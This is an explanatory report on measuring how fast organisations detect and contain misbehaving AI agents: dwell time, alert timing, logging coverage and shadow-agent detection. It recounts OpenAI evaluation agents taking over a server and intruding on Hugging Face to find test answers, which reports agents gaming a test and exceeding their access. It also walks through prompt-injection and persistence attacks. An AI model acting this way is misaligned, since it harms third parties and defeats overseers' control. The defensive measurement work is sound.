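# Security metrics for AI agents: dwell time, logging coverage, alert explainability and time to first alert

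## What the four measures are and why agents complicate them

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it act on other systems as well as produce text. Organisations give agents access to command lines, mailboxes and cloud accounts, and agents sometimes use that access in ways nobody permitted. This may happen because an attacker steered the agent, someone configured it badly, or the model pursued its task by means its owners would have forbidden.

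Four measures describe how well an organisation copes when this happens. Dwell time is how long the unauthorised activity runs before a responsible person realises what it is. Time to first alert is how long it runs before a monitoring system flags any of it. Logging coverage is the share of the agents' actions that leaves a usable record. Alert explainability is how well someone reading an alert can work out from it what happened, why the system flagged it and what to do.

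### One task, from instruction to result

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, describes a coding assistant with web access and a shell (a tool for running commands on a computer). A developer asks it to find trending Python projects and set one up locally. The model plans a step and picks a tool. The software around it runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model plans again. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses. In this example, the agent fetches a list of projects, chooses one, copies its code to the developer's machine and runs the setup. Each step involves at least one tool call, which is a single request to a tool, with its arguments and result. The developer gets a message that the project is ready and may never look at the calls behind it.

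A log is the stored record of these calls. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company began logging the coding agents on its developers' laptops after realising that it had no record of what the agents did. A typical entry holds the time, the user, the machine, the model, the session, the name of the tool and the exact command or file path. Elastic chose to leave out file contents, prompts and the model's responses, so an investigator can see what an agent did but has to infer why.

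A detector is anything that examines this activity for signs of trouble. It can be a simple saved search for agents that read files of cryptographic keys. It can also be another model. For example, IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI has a system that reviews its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes of completion, gives each a category and a severity, and alerts a team. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) put the detector in the agent's own loop. After each tool call, the agent checks itself against plain-language rules, such as whether a sensitive file has just been placed in an unprotected directory. They report detection rates above 90% on three kinds of agent. However, the agent is judging its own conduct, and Dehghantanha advises that security tests should never let the system under test grade itself.

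An alert is a message from a monitoring system that flags particular activity for attention. It usually goes to a security operations team, which monitors an organisation's systems and responds when something is wrong. Much of the team's work is triage, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes as separating false positives from genuine incidents and assigning a severity to what remains. An alert is therefore only a suspicion. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) advise declaring an incident only when the activity meets criteria the organisation has already defined.

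### The sequence of an incident

Suppose the project's README, the introductory file that comes with the code, contains a line telling AI systems to download and execute the program at a given address. In Dehghantanha's scenario, the agent treats the line as an instruction and runs the program through its shell. This is an incident, which here means one or more connected unauthorised actions by or through an agent. The clock times below are invented for illustration.

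| Moment | In the example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised action | The agent downloads and runs the stranger's program | 10:03 |
| First record | The command arrives in the central log | 10:04 |
| First alert | A detector flags a download followed at once by execution | 10:40 |
| Recognition | An analyst reads the alert and the log and concludes that this is an incident | 13:15 |
| Containment | The team isolates the machine and revokes the credentials on it, which ends the activity | 13:30 |
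| Disclosure | The organisation informs the people affected | Two days later |

The four measures fit onto this sequence as follows:

- Time to first alert runs from the first unauthorised action to the first alert, here 37 minutes.
- Dwell time runs from the first unauthorised action to recognition, here 3 hours 12 minutes.
- Logging coverage decides how likely it is that there is a first record at all. It is a share of all tool calls, inside and outside incidents.
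- Alert explainability bears on the stretch between alert and recognition, here 2 hours 35 minutes.

Real incidents seldom have a start as clear as 10:03 (the line in the README may have been there for days), and an organisation may recognise an incident without any alert. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on the security firm's investigations of the previous year, found that an outside party notified the victim in 34% of cases and the intruders did so in another 14%. An organisation that learns of an incident in either way may have a dwell time but no time to first alert.

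Staff can also receive an alert and fail to recognize what it means. On 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations took over an internal server that supplied software packages. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a systematic search of the network for open services. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the overloaded server had failed, a second alert led responders to evidence of an administrator-level compromise, and they took the server offline that day. The first alert came within about a day of the takeover, but staff took another eight days to act on the problem it pointed to.

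### How the measures depend on one another

A detector that reads logs cannot flag a call that was never logged. Monitoring coverage, the share of all tool calls that are both logged and examined by a detector or a person, therefore cannot exceed logging coverage. It is often lower because many organisations store logs that they never examine.

The effect of a gap in the logs depends on how the missing records are distributed. With 90% logging coverage, an incident of five unauthorised calls on one machine has a 0.1⁵ chance, or one in 100,000, of going entirely unrecorded if the missing 10% is scattered at random over all calls. The chance rises to one in ten if the missing 10% consists of every call on one machine in ten, assuming the machines are equally busy. Elastic had gaps concentrated on particular machines because its coding tool read the logging configuration only at startup. A machine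 sent nothing until its user restarted the program, while the deployment showed green everywhere.

Logs also limit how far back anyone can date the start of an incident. Mandiant found that intrusions with one stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. A victim that has only its own 90 days of logs cannot show a dwell time longer than 90 days, however long the intruder was there. Better logging can therefore raise the measured dwell time. An organisation that extends its retention to two years will start tracing incidents back to earlier first actions, and a manager who sees only the trend line will conclude that security has declined.

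Making detectors more sensitive is an easy way to shorten time to first alert, but it gives analysts more alerts to review. *Let the Dominos Fall! SOC and IR Metrics for ROI*, a blog post from the security vendor Darktrace, describes analysts spending their time on alerts about activity that other controls had already blocked, while more alerts kept arriving. The first alert for a real incident may then fire within a minute but sit in the queue for a day, so time to first alert falls while dwell time rises. An alert that nobody understands prolongs dwell time just as an unopened one does, because dwell time ends when a person reaches a conclusion.

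### Where the measures come from

Dwell time comes from investigations of human intruders, where it means the time an attacker spends inside a network before someone notices. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant has published its annual report on such investigations for 17 years. Dwell time is usually measured in days. Detection and response times come from security operations, where managers use mean time to detect and mean time to respond to judge a team's performance.

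The two traditions overlap, and people confuse them. Darktrace treats mean time to detection and dwell time as two names for the same thing. That does little harm when every alert promptly leads to recognition. At OpenAI in June, it would have hidden the delay between alert and recognition, because "detected" could mean either 27 June or 5 July.

Some of this has already been applied to agents. Dehghantanha proposes measuring time to contain, from the start of an incident to its containment, and recommends reporting the median and the slowest cases over a series of controlled drills. Logging has fewer established numerical measures to borrow. Nelson and colleagues ask organisations to generate log records and make them available for continuous monitoring, but an organisation could claim to meet that requirement whether it logs a small or a large share of its activity.

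### What agents change

Agents act with valid credentials. Many hold access tokens for mail, payment or cloud services, and a coding agent typically works under its developer's own account. Elastic points out that monitoring software on a laptop can't distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's. Detectors built to catch break-ins therefore have little to detect. The agents at OpenAI had first set up a message board in May using shared credentials the company had issued them, without exploiting any vulnerability. For this reason, Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam argues in the Computer Weekly interview *Exabeam* for treating agents as insider threats.

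A record of a command is therefore incomplete unless it also shows whether a person or an agent issued it. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, also ask how to tie each agent action to the human who authorised it.

Agents also act quickly. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, of an intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions in just under 108 hours, or some 163 an hour, including nights and a weekend, and counts only the actions investigators could recover. Across a whole organisation, the volume reaches thousands an hour. Elastic's 13 million events in two months average roughly 9,000 an hour from some 1,100 machines, although one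 tool call can produce more than one event.

An agent can take many more actions than a person at a keyboard in the same dwell time. Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025 was 14 days, in which an agent working at 163 actions an hour would take about 55,000 actions. This speed also slows recognition, because someone has to make sense of all those actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse the attack log in hours, when such work would usually take days. The company also changed its alerting so that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

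An agent given the same instruction twice may make different calls in a different order, partly because language models choose their words with some randomness and partly because the material the agent reads along the way has changed. A detector that looks for a fixed sequence of commands will miss the variants. In Computer Weekly, Wilson recommends that security teams learn what is normal for an agent and look for departures from it, an approach his company sells. Normal behaviour may be hard to define for something so variable, but counts over a longer period seem to hold up better than exact sequences. In Elastic's example, a machine whose agents usually read about four credential files a day is worth checking when they read twenty in an hour, outside the project they are working on. An alert that fires in one drill may also fail to fire in the next, so Dehghantanha advises running several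 trials of each case.

Finally, an incident may have no attacker. The legal definition that Nelson and colleagues use allows for this, because it counts a violation of an organisation's own security policies as an incident, whoever or whatever commits it. When Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion, it described an autonomous agent framework running on an unknown model. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been looking for the answers to a test, a case covered in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The incident was an ordinary intrusion for Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it involved only its own software doing an assigned task by forbidden means.

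When there is no attacker, there is no break-in to measure from, so the default starting point here is the first unauthorised action. That action is also harder to recognise, because an agent's misconduct can look so much like its job. Agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to probe things, for example, so a port sweep traced to such an evaluation is easy to explain as innocent. Xiao and colleagues make the general point that whether an agent's action is safe often depends more on intent and context than on any fixed boundary. An organisation that has never written down what a given agent may do will have trouble saying when the agent first went beyond that, which makes every duration measured from that moment uncertain.

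### Agents as the thing measured

A separate body of work measures AI tools that help security teams, and its figures are easy to confuse with the four measures. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) cites a system that cut mean time to respond from 45.2 seconds to 8.6. Wilson says his company's agents let analysts work three to five times faster. These figures measure how useful a tool is to defenders, whereas the four measures are meant to show how long the same tool could misbehave, or act for an intruder, before anyone noticed.

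One product can be both a security tool and an agent that needs monitoring. Booth and colleagues list agents that do security work as a separate use case, with a higher risk because the data they handle are so sensitive. An agent that sorts alerts may well shorten its owner's dwell time, but it is also one more agent with credentials, and the organisation should include its tool calls when it calculates logging coverage.

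## Setting the incident clock and computing dwell time

Dwell time is the difference between two timestamps, and most disagreements about it are about which two to use. An organisation can settle this in advance by keeping an incident record for every incident, with the same set of timestamps and facts each time, and computing all its durations from that record.

In an invented case, an attacker adds hidden text to a supplier's public help page on Monday at 09:00. The text instructs any AI agent that reads it to look up customer records and email them to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, hostile text that an agent reads and obeys. On Wednesday at 14:00:00, a company's purchasing agent opens the page. Twenty seconds later it retrieves a customer record, which it has no permission to do. An alert fires at 14:30 but waits in the queue overnight. On Thursday at 09:00 an analyst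 reads it, checks the log and concludes that this is an incident. By 09:40 the response team has revoked the agent's credentials and deleted the hidden text from its memory.

### The incident record

| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | When the hostile text, file or setting came into place, if anyone can tell | Monday 09:00:00 |
| First contact | When the agent first read it | Wednesday 14:00:00 |
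| First unauthorised action (F) | The time, the tool call and the rule it broke | Wednesday 14:00:20, lookup of a customer record |
| First alert (A) | The first alert that refers to activity in the incident | Wednesday 14:30:00 |
| Recognition (R) | When a responsible person concluded that this was an incident, and who | Thursday 09:00:00, duty analyst |
| Containment (C) | When the unauthorised activity could no longer continue, and what stopped it | Thursday 09:40:00, loss of credentials |
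| Last unauthorised action | The latest one in the logs | Thursday 09:31:00 |
| Agents and sessions | Every agent, session and account involved | One of each |
| Unauthorised actions before recognition | A count from the logs | 310 |
| Means of discovery | An alert, chance, an outside party or a search of old logs | Alert |
| Limits on the start | The earliest and latest possible F, and whether the logs reach back far enough | Exact; logs cover 90 days |

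The first unauthorised action (F) is the hardest field to fill, because a log line rarely shows whether the agent had permission. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. This includes the exact tools the agent invoked, with arguments and responses, the identity it acted under, and the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task. An investigator needs all of these to date F, since a lookup that is unauthorised in one task might be legitimate for an agent working for the sales team.

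The agent's written reasoning can also help show whether an odd but permitted call was already part of the attack. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public incident databases usually lack such material because it is sensitive. They recommend that developers and deployers keep what investigators may need and share it on request.

Each timestamp should have its source beside it. Pustozerova and colleagues mention inconsistent clocks as one difficulty in reporting on agents that run across several systems. A clock that is a minute fast hardly affects a dwell time of 19 hours, but it can make an alert that fires within seconds appear to precede the action it flags. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that a compromised agent may alter logs, so a time from a log the agent could write to is less reliable than one from a server the agent can't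 alter.

Storing timestamps is better than storing durations, because anyone can later use the timestamps to compute durations under a different definition. VERIS, a public scheme for recording security incidents, has switched between the two and now collects durations. Its documentation still recommends that organisations keep exact dates and times for internal use and omit the finer detail when sharing records.

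### Four durations and some competing definitions

The record yields four durations:

- Time to first alert = A − F = 29 minutes 40 seconds
- Time to recognition = R − A = 18 hours 30 minutes
- Dwell time = R − F = 18 hours 59 minutes 40 seconds
- Time to containment = C − F = 19 hours 39 minutes 40 seconds

Dwell time is the sum of time to first alert (A − F) and time to recognition. Here, nearly all the delay came after the alert, although A − F can include delays inside the alerting system. If no alert had fired, A, time to first alert and time to recognition would all stay empty.

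The timestamps can come in a different order. Suppose an automatic control had suspended the agent at 14:31 on Wednesday. Time to containment would fall to 30 minutes 40 seconds, but dwell time would still be 19 hours, because nobody knew until Thursday what the control had stopped. An organisation would need to report both figures to show the control's effect and how long the alert went unread.

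Incident responders roughly agree on the purpose of dwell time, but they stop measuring it at different points. OWASP SAMM's *Incident Management*, part of a guide to software security practice, uses the term for the period before an incident is detected. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, measures it until the intruder has been detected and removed, which adds 40 minutes in the example and could add weeks in a difficult clean-up. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of simulated attacks, instead uses the term for an attacking agent's pause between steps, which can be as short as one second.

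Containment, at the end of the incident clock, has a similar problem. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives IBM's mean time to identify and contain a breach as 247 days, with 183 days to identify it and 64 to contain it. IBM therefore starts the containment clock at identification. On that reading, the company in the example took 40 minutes to contain its incident.

Dehghantanha proposes a time-to-contain metric that counts either an automatic kill switch or an operator's action as containment, but the definition includes no rule for choosing the start time. This isn't a problem in a drill, where the tester knows when the exercise began. In a real prompt injection, the choice of start time can affect the measured time more than anything the responders do.

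### Where the clock starts

The table gives the result for each plausible start in the example.

| Clock starts at | To first alert | To recognition | To containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting of the text | 53 h 30 min | 72 h | 72 h 40 min |
| The agent reading it | 30 min | 19 h | 19 h 40 min |
| First unauthorised call | 29 min 40 s | 18 h 59 min 40 s | 19 h 39 min 40 s |

The agent reads and acts almost simultaneously here, but the 53 hours between planting and the first call nearly quadruple the dwell time. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls the time between an attack's introduction and its harmful effect the installation-to-execution gap. The gap is zero when the agent reads an instruction and does the harm within the same model call. It can also last for part of a session, or for several sessions if the instruction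 enters long-term memory. A trigger hidden in the model during training may wait for thousands of sessions. Chu also describes gradual drift, in which an agent's behaviour goes wrong through accumulated exposure to biased material. In that case nothing was planted, so there is no planting time to record.

Long gaps can occur without a persistent attacker. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) models an attacker who injects text once and then disappears. The text may take effect immediately, take effect later through the agent's own list of scheduled tasks, or stay in memory until a user raises a related subject.

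The first unauthorised action is the better default starting point. The company can usually date it from its own logs, but may never learn when the planting on the supplier's website happened. Every kind of incident also has a first unauthorised action, including drift. Most importantly, a clock that starts at planting includes delays the defenders had no part in. If the agent had opened the help page a week later and everyone had then reacted at the same speed, dwell time from planting would have been 240 hours instead of 72.

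Still, starting the clock at planting has some merit. If the hostile text had been in the company's own document store, the security team would have had 53 hours to find it before any harm was done, and a dwell time of 19 hours does not show that missed chance. Filling in the planting field whenever possible and reporting the interval from planting to first action separately solves this.

Memory makes the choice harder, because saving the hostile instruction may itself be an unauthorised action. Chu observes that in attacks that span sessions, the injection looks like a normal write to memory and the exploitation like a normal read, and that no single session contains evidence of both. An investigator who examines only the session where the harm occurred will therefore start the clock too late. The organisation needs a written rule on whether its agents may store instructions from outside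 sources. If they may not, F is the moment of the write, even if nothing else happens for weeks.

Scheduled tasks work the same way. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to write a malicious script and install an hourly job that runs it. An hour later, the operating system runs the script outside the agent's processes, and the script connects to the attacker. The connection looks like an isolated event in the logs. F is the installation of the job, and an investigator who cannot link the connection to the agent will date the incident an hour late or fail to see that an agent was involved.

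### Where the clock stops

Recognition is a judgement that can't be observed directly, so the record needs an observable substitute, such as the time the analyst declared the incident in the ticketing system. The analyst should enter that time immediately, because after an investigation people tend to remember having known earlier than they did.

The end of the agent's session is often the wrong time to record as containment. The hourly job in *AgentLoupe*, for example, keeps running after the agent exits. Restarting the agent may not contain the incident either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes tests of AgentWorm, an attack in which a single message leads an agent to write a malicious instruction into its own startup configuration. The instruction survived five restarts in all 90 persistence trials. Even if the harmful command was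 blocked, the agent could still carry the instruction and pass it on to other agents without doing any damage itself.

Nelson and colleagues describe containment as preventing an incident from expanding, and treat removing malware and entry points as a later step, eradication. By the stricter definition used here, an incident that has stopped spreading but continues on one machine is not yet contained. The team must at least have isolated the agent so that whatever remains cannot act, but it need not have removed every trace. If the activity starts again from the same cause, the team should reopen the same record and move C to the later time, because a second record would count one long incident as two short ones.

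### Incidents without an attacker

VERIS has a milestone for the first malicious action, which it restricts to intentional acts. If an agent deleted a customer database to free up disk space, that field would stay empty. The field for the first unauthorised action can still be filled in, because it does not depend on intent. OWASP SAMM's definition of a security incident likewise includes both negligent and malicious behaviour.

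Permission has to mean what the organisation decided to allow, which can differ from what its systems allowed. Suppose an administrator mistakenly gives a reporting agent write access to the payroll database on 1 March, and the agent first changes a salary on 10 May. The clock starts on 10 May because nobody had decided that a reporting agent should edit salaries, even though the software allowed the change. The date of the administrator's mistake, 1 March, goes in the planting field.

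If the organisation has no written rule for dating F, two reviewers can date it independently, and the organisation should report dwell time as the range between their results. For example, if one reviewer picks a network scan at 10:00, the other picks a login at 16:00, and recognition came at 10:00 the next day, dwell time is between 18 and 24 hours.

### Exposure is not dwell time

The payroll agent had improper access for ten weeks before it used it. Such access is common. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports an analysis by the company Arrakis Security of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days but kept their access, and 19% of agents used keys or tokens that never expire. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents by sending an unsigned web request. (Some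 of the agents run only monthly or quarterly, so not all of these are forgotten.)

These are serious weaknesses, but they have no dwell time, because the clock starts only when an unauthorised action occurs. Exposure time measures them instead. It runs from the moment an unauthorised party could use a credential until someone revokes or misuses it. If a developer accidentally publishes an agent's key on 1 March, a stranger first uses it on 20 May, and the company recognises the misuse on 22 May, the exposure time is 80 days and the dwell time is two. If the company finds and revokes the key before anyone uses it, there is only an exposure time.

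An organisation needs good logs before it can claim that nobody used an exposed key. If its logs cover only the last 60 of the 80 days, it can claim only "no known use". If the agent published the key itself, against its instructions, the publication is an unauthorised action, so dwell time runs from 1 March.

### Many agents, one incident

An investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security. If the agents' owner had recorded each one as a separate incident, that attack would have dominated its incident statistics for years.

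Actions belong in one record when they share a cause or depend on each other, such as when several agents read the same planted text, used the same stolen credential or passed instructions among themselves. For the whole incident, F is the time of the earliest unauthorised action by any agent, R is the time of the first recognition, and C is the time when the last agent could no longer continue.

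Suppose a second agent at the company had read the same help page on Wednesday at 16:00, and the team found and stopped it only on Friday at 15:00. Dwell time for the incident remains 19 hours, but time to containment rises to 49 hours. The second agent went unnoticed for up to 47 hours, which is not reflected in the incident's dwell time, so the record should keep each agent's times even though only one set enters the statistics. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to look for signs of an incident on other potential targets. If responders skip this check, the incident may continue elsewhere indefinitely.

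### Counting dwell in actions

Dwell time is a poor measure of how much an agent did. If one agent makes 2,000 unauthorised calls in ten minutes and another makes six in ten days, the second incident looks far worse by dwell time. An organisation should therefore also report the number of unauthorised actions from F up to recognition. In the example this is 310, of which eight came before the first alert.

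Even intrusions by people can now include steps that take only seconds. Mandiant found that the median time between one group of intruders gaining access and handing it to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A record that holds only dates would show both intervals as zero days.

The action count includes only what the logs captured. If they cover 80% of the agent's calls and the gaps are random, 310 recorded actions imply about 388 real ones (310 ÷ 0.8), but if the gaps are concentrated on one machine, this correction is unreliable. An agent that retries a blocked call 200 times adds 200 to the count without achieving anything, so it helps to count successful actions separately. One shell command can run a script that deletes ten thousand files while another lists an empty folder, so a short breakdown into calls that read data, changed something or sent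 data out is usually more informative than the total.

If an investigator cannot separate the unauthorised calls from the agent's ordinary work, they can count every call the agent made between F and R and label the total as an upper limit on the number of unauthorised calls in the logs.

### Why a mean is not enough

Suppose an organisation has ten incidents in a year, with dwell times of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 19, 72 and 2,400 hours. The mean is 252 hours, which is longer than nine of the ten dwell times. Without the last incident, the mean is 13 hours. The median, the midpoint when the values are in order, is 5 hours with the last incident and 4 without it.

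The median describes the typical incident well but doesn't reflect the 100-day incident, which may have done most of the damage, so the report should include upper percentiles too. The 90th percentile here, the ninth of the ten values, is 72 hours. That still misses the longest incident, so the report should also give the maximum and the number of incidents. With only ten incidents, the 95th percentile is the same as the maximum, and it is simplest to list all the values.

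Means have the advantage that the means for each stage add up to the mean for the whole incident, so IBM can split its 247 days into 183 and 64. Medians cannot be split this way. Suppose the first alert in three incidents came after 1, 2 and 9 hours, and recognition followed 9, 2 and 1 hours later. The median of each stage is 2 hours, but the dwell times are 10, 4 and 10 hours, with a median of 10. An organisation that wants to show which stage takes the most time can reasonably report means for that purpose, alongside the median and percentiles of total dwell time.

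A median can also move because the mix of incidents has changed. Mandiant reports that its global median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, and links the rise to the number of espionage cases and of North Korean IT workers operating inside companies. Both groups had a median of 122 days. The overall figure could therefore have risen even if defenders were as quick as before against each type of intruder. Agent incidents vary at least as much, so prompt injections, configuration errors and misconduct by the agent itself should each have their own median where there are enough incidents.

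### Incidents nobody has found yet

An incident enters the data only when someone finds it. The slowest ones are therefore missing from any recent period, which makes the organisation look faster than it is. Statisticians call this right truncation. It is worse than knowing about an incident without knowing its length, because nothing in the data marks the gap. (Drills avoid this, since the tester knows about every planted event, including those still undetected when the drill ends.)

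Suppose an organisation finds half its incidents after 2 days and the other half after 100, and it reports dwell time for incidents that began in the last 90 days. The report can't include any of the slow incidents, because none of them has been found yet. The median, mean and 90th percentile dwell times are therefore all 2 days.

An incident that began *a* days ago can appear in the data only if its dwell time is at most *a* days. Let G(x) be the true share of incidents that the organisation finds within x days. Among recorded incidents that began *a* days ago, the share with a dwell time of at most x days is G(x) ÷ G(a). In the example, G(2) and G(90) are both 0.5, so the ratio is 1. The organisation therefore appears to find every incident within 2 days, although it finds only half of them in that time.

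The distortion fades as more time passes after the period. Suppose one fast and one slow incident begin on each of the 90 days, and the organisation later recalculates the figures for that same period.

| Date of calculation | Fast incidents found | Slow incidents found | Median dwell time | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 90 | 88 | 0 | 2 days | 2 days |
| Day 145 | 90 | 45 | 2 days | 100 days |
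| Day 190 | 90 | 90 | 51 days | 100 days |

On day 145 the median still doesn't reflect the problem, although a third of the known incidents took 100 days to find. The 90th percentile has already risen, which is another reason to publish it. The final median of 51 days is the midpoint between 2 and 100, and no incident took 51 days to find. Saying that the incidents fall into two groups would be more informative.

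An organisation can deal with this by grouping incidents by the quarter in which they began, marking recent quarters as provisional and restating them for at least a year. A common alternative is to group incidents by discovery date, which gives the right mix of fast and slow ones if incidents begin at a steady rate. Mandiant does something similar by covering the investigations it conducted in a calendar year, which can include intrusions that began long before.

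However, the number of agents is rarely steady. If incidents double every 50 days, the slow ones discovered today began when incidents were about a quarter as frequent. Fast incidents will outnumber them by about four to one, and the median is 2 days again. The age of the fleet also limits dwell time, since an organisation that deployed its first agent 60 days ago cannot have a dwell time above 60 days. Statistical methods can estimate delays from truncated data, but they cannot recover delays longer than the period of observation. A new programme should report the age of its fleet next to its dwell time.

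### Retention and searches of old logs

Truncation removes whole incidents from the data, and short log retention cuts off the beginning of those that remain. If an agent began misusing a database 200 days before anyone recognised it, but the logs go back only 90 days, the right entry for dwell time is "at least 90 days", with a note that the evidence of misuse goes back to the start of the logs.

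When some dwell times are recorded only as "at least 90 days", a median is easier to use than a mean. If three of ten incidents have that entry and the other seven are shorter, the median is the same whatever the three true values are, but the mean can't be computed without guessing them. Once more than half the entries are "at least 90 days", the median is also "at least 90 days", and the organisation should report it in those words.

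Keeping logs for longer reduces the problem but may not remove it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and that this period may expire before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker has built up gradually. Retention also limits which incidents an organisation can find. If an agent misbehaved for one hour and left no trace except in the logs, the organisation can't discover the incident after those logs expire.

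Searching old logs, by contrast, raises the measured dwell time. A security team might write a new detector for agents that read credential files and run it over two years of stored tool calls. Say the company had already found ten incidents that quarter, with a median dwell time of 2 days, and the search turns up another twelve, each between 200 and 600 days old. The median of all 22 is now over 200 days. If a manager judges the team by that number, the team has a reason not to search again.

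The means-of-discovery field prevents this, because it lets the organisation report incidents found by searches on a separate line. The organisation can also add each of these incidents to the quarter in which it began, correcting a figure that was too low.

Searches also turn up incidents that ended long ago. If an agent sent out files for an hour in March and the company discovered it only in October, the dwell time is seven months, but the time from the first to the last unauthorised action is one hour. Both belong in the report, because the hour limits how much the agent itself could have taken, and any password in those files may have stayed in use for the seven months.

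## Measuring how much of what agents do is logged

Dwell times and counts of unauthorised actions both come from logs, so an organisation needs to know how much its logs leave out. Logging coverage is the share of tool calls that have usable records. Those records are easy to count, and most of the difficulty is in establishing the total number of calls, because unlogged calls leave no record to count.

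### Agents, sessions and calls

Suppose a company knows of 20 agents and logs 19 of them. Each of those 19 runs 20 sessions a day (a session is one run of an agent, from instruction to result) and makes 20 tool calls per session. The unlogged agent writes code and runs 120 sessions a day, with 95 calls in each. The company also has five agents it doesn't know about, which make 6,000 calls a day in 100 sessions.

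| Unit | Logged | Known total | Apparent coverage | True total | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 19 | 20 | 95% | 25 | 76% |
| Sessions | 380 | 500 | 76% | 600 | 63% |
| Tool calls | 7,600 | 19,000 | 40% | 25,000 | 30% |

The company could truthfully report that it monitors 95% of its known agents, even though it has logged less than a third of what its agents do. Calls are the best unit for measuring coverage because investigators use them to reconstruct incidents. Counting sessions can also overstate coverage, since a session may count as logged even if only one of its 95 calls was logged.

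The apparent figure in every row leaves out unknown agents. A company's apparent coverage will fall when it finds them, so the report should give the date of the last search for unknown agents and the number it added.

Some figures that sound like coverage are counts with no total to compare them against. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system at Uber that reached more than 7,200 machines and processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Calculating the percentage of sessions covered would also require the total number that Uber's agents ran.

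### Finding the agents nobody listed

An employee can write a working agent in a few dozen lines of Python and run it without installing anything new, so it never appears in a software inventory. Network monitoring may show that a laptop has an encrypted connection, but not which program opened it. If the agent's model runs on the laptop, there may be no outside traffic to see.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, also argue against relying on behaviour alone. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so does a package installer. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if their behaviour differs only in the service they talk to. A detector that ignores which service a program talks to has to flag both twins or neither.

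Their own tool, Agent Detector, scans a Windows laptop every hour. Its main rule for home-made agents looks for a program that is connected to a known AI service and has started a command shell. To identify the service, the tool compares the connection's address with address ranges that AI providers publish, or with the laptop's DNS cache, a temporary record of the names it has recently looked up. It also checks for installed AI products, configuration files and traces of past use.

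Canale and Soulis tested it on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads, three of which behaved like the agents. Most of the agents contacted real AI services with invalid keys and sent harmless commands to a shell. The table shows which programs each detector flagged in at least three of five runs.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Ordinary workloads flagged (of 9) |
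|---|---|---|
| List of product names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script interpreters | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Canale and Soulis point out that the perfect score overstates how well the tool works. The tool found two of the agents in only three of five runs. Some of the test cases had earlier exposed faults that the developers then fixed, so those cases were no longer a fair test. Every scan also ran within seconds of the agent's start, when the agent is easiest to detect.

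In further tests, the tool lost that advantage within five minutes for the many AI services that share their network addresses with unrelated websites. It depends on the DNS cache to identify these services, and could no longer identify a connection once the cached name had expired. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that holds one such connection open all day. In 40 scans at random moments, the tool detected an intermittently connected agent 15 times. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds and exited before the scan, one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and one that reached its model through a relay the tool didn't recognize.

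One detection is enough to add an agent to an inventory. If each scan has a 15 in 40 chance of detecting an agent, eight hourly scans have a 98% chance of detecting it at least once, assuming that it works all day and that the scans don't repeatedly coincide with its pauses. An agent that runs for five seconds a day has about a 1 in 720 chance of running during an hourly scan. Canale and Soulis suggest continuous monitoring for such agents but did not test it. Each scan takes about 154 milliseconds, and scanning uses less than ten seconds of processor time per laptop per day.

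### Five shares to multiply

A tool call counts towards monitoring coverage only if it meets five conditions. Each percentage below is a share of the calls that met all the earlier conditions, starting from 100,000 calls.

| Condition | Share | Calls left |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation knows the agent | 95% | 95,000 |
| The agent has logging | 90% | 85,500 |
| The log captured the call | 95% | 81,225 |
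| The record has all the necessary fields | 80% | 64,980 |
| A detector or a person examined the record | 90% | 58,482 |

Multiplying the first four shares (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80) gives logging coverage of about 65%. Multiplying that by the fifth share, 0.90, gives monitoring coverage of about 58%. Every share in the table is at least 80%, so a manager who sees the five figures on separate dashboards may well believe that coverage is around 90%.

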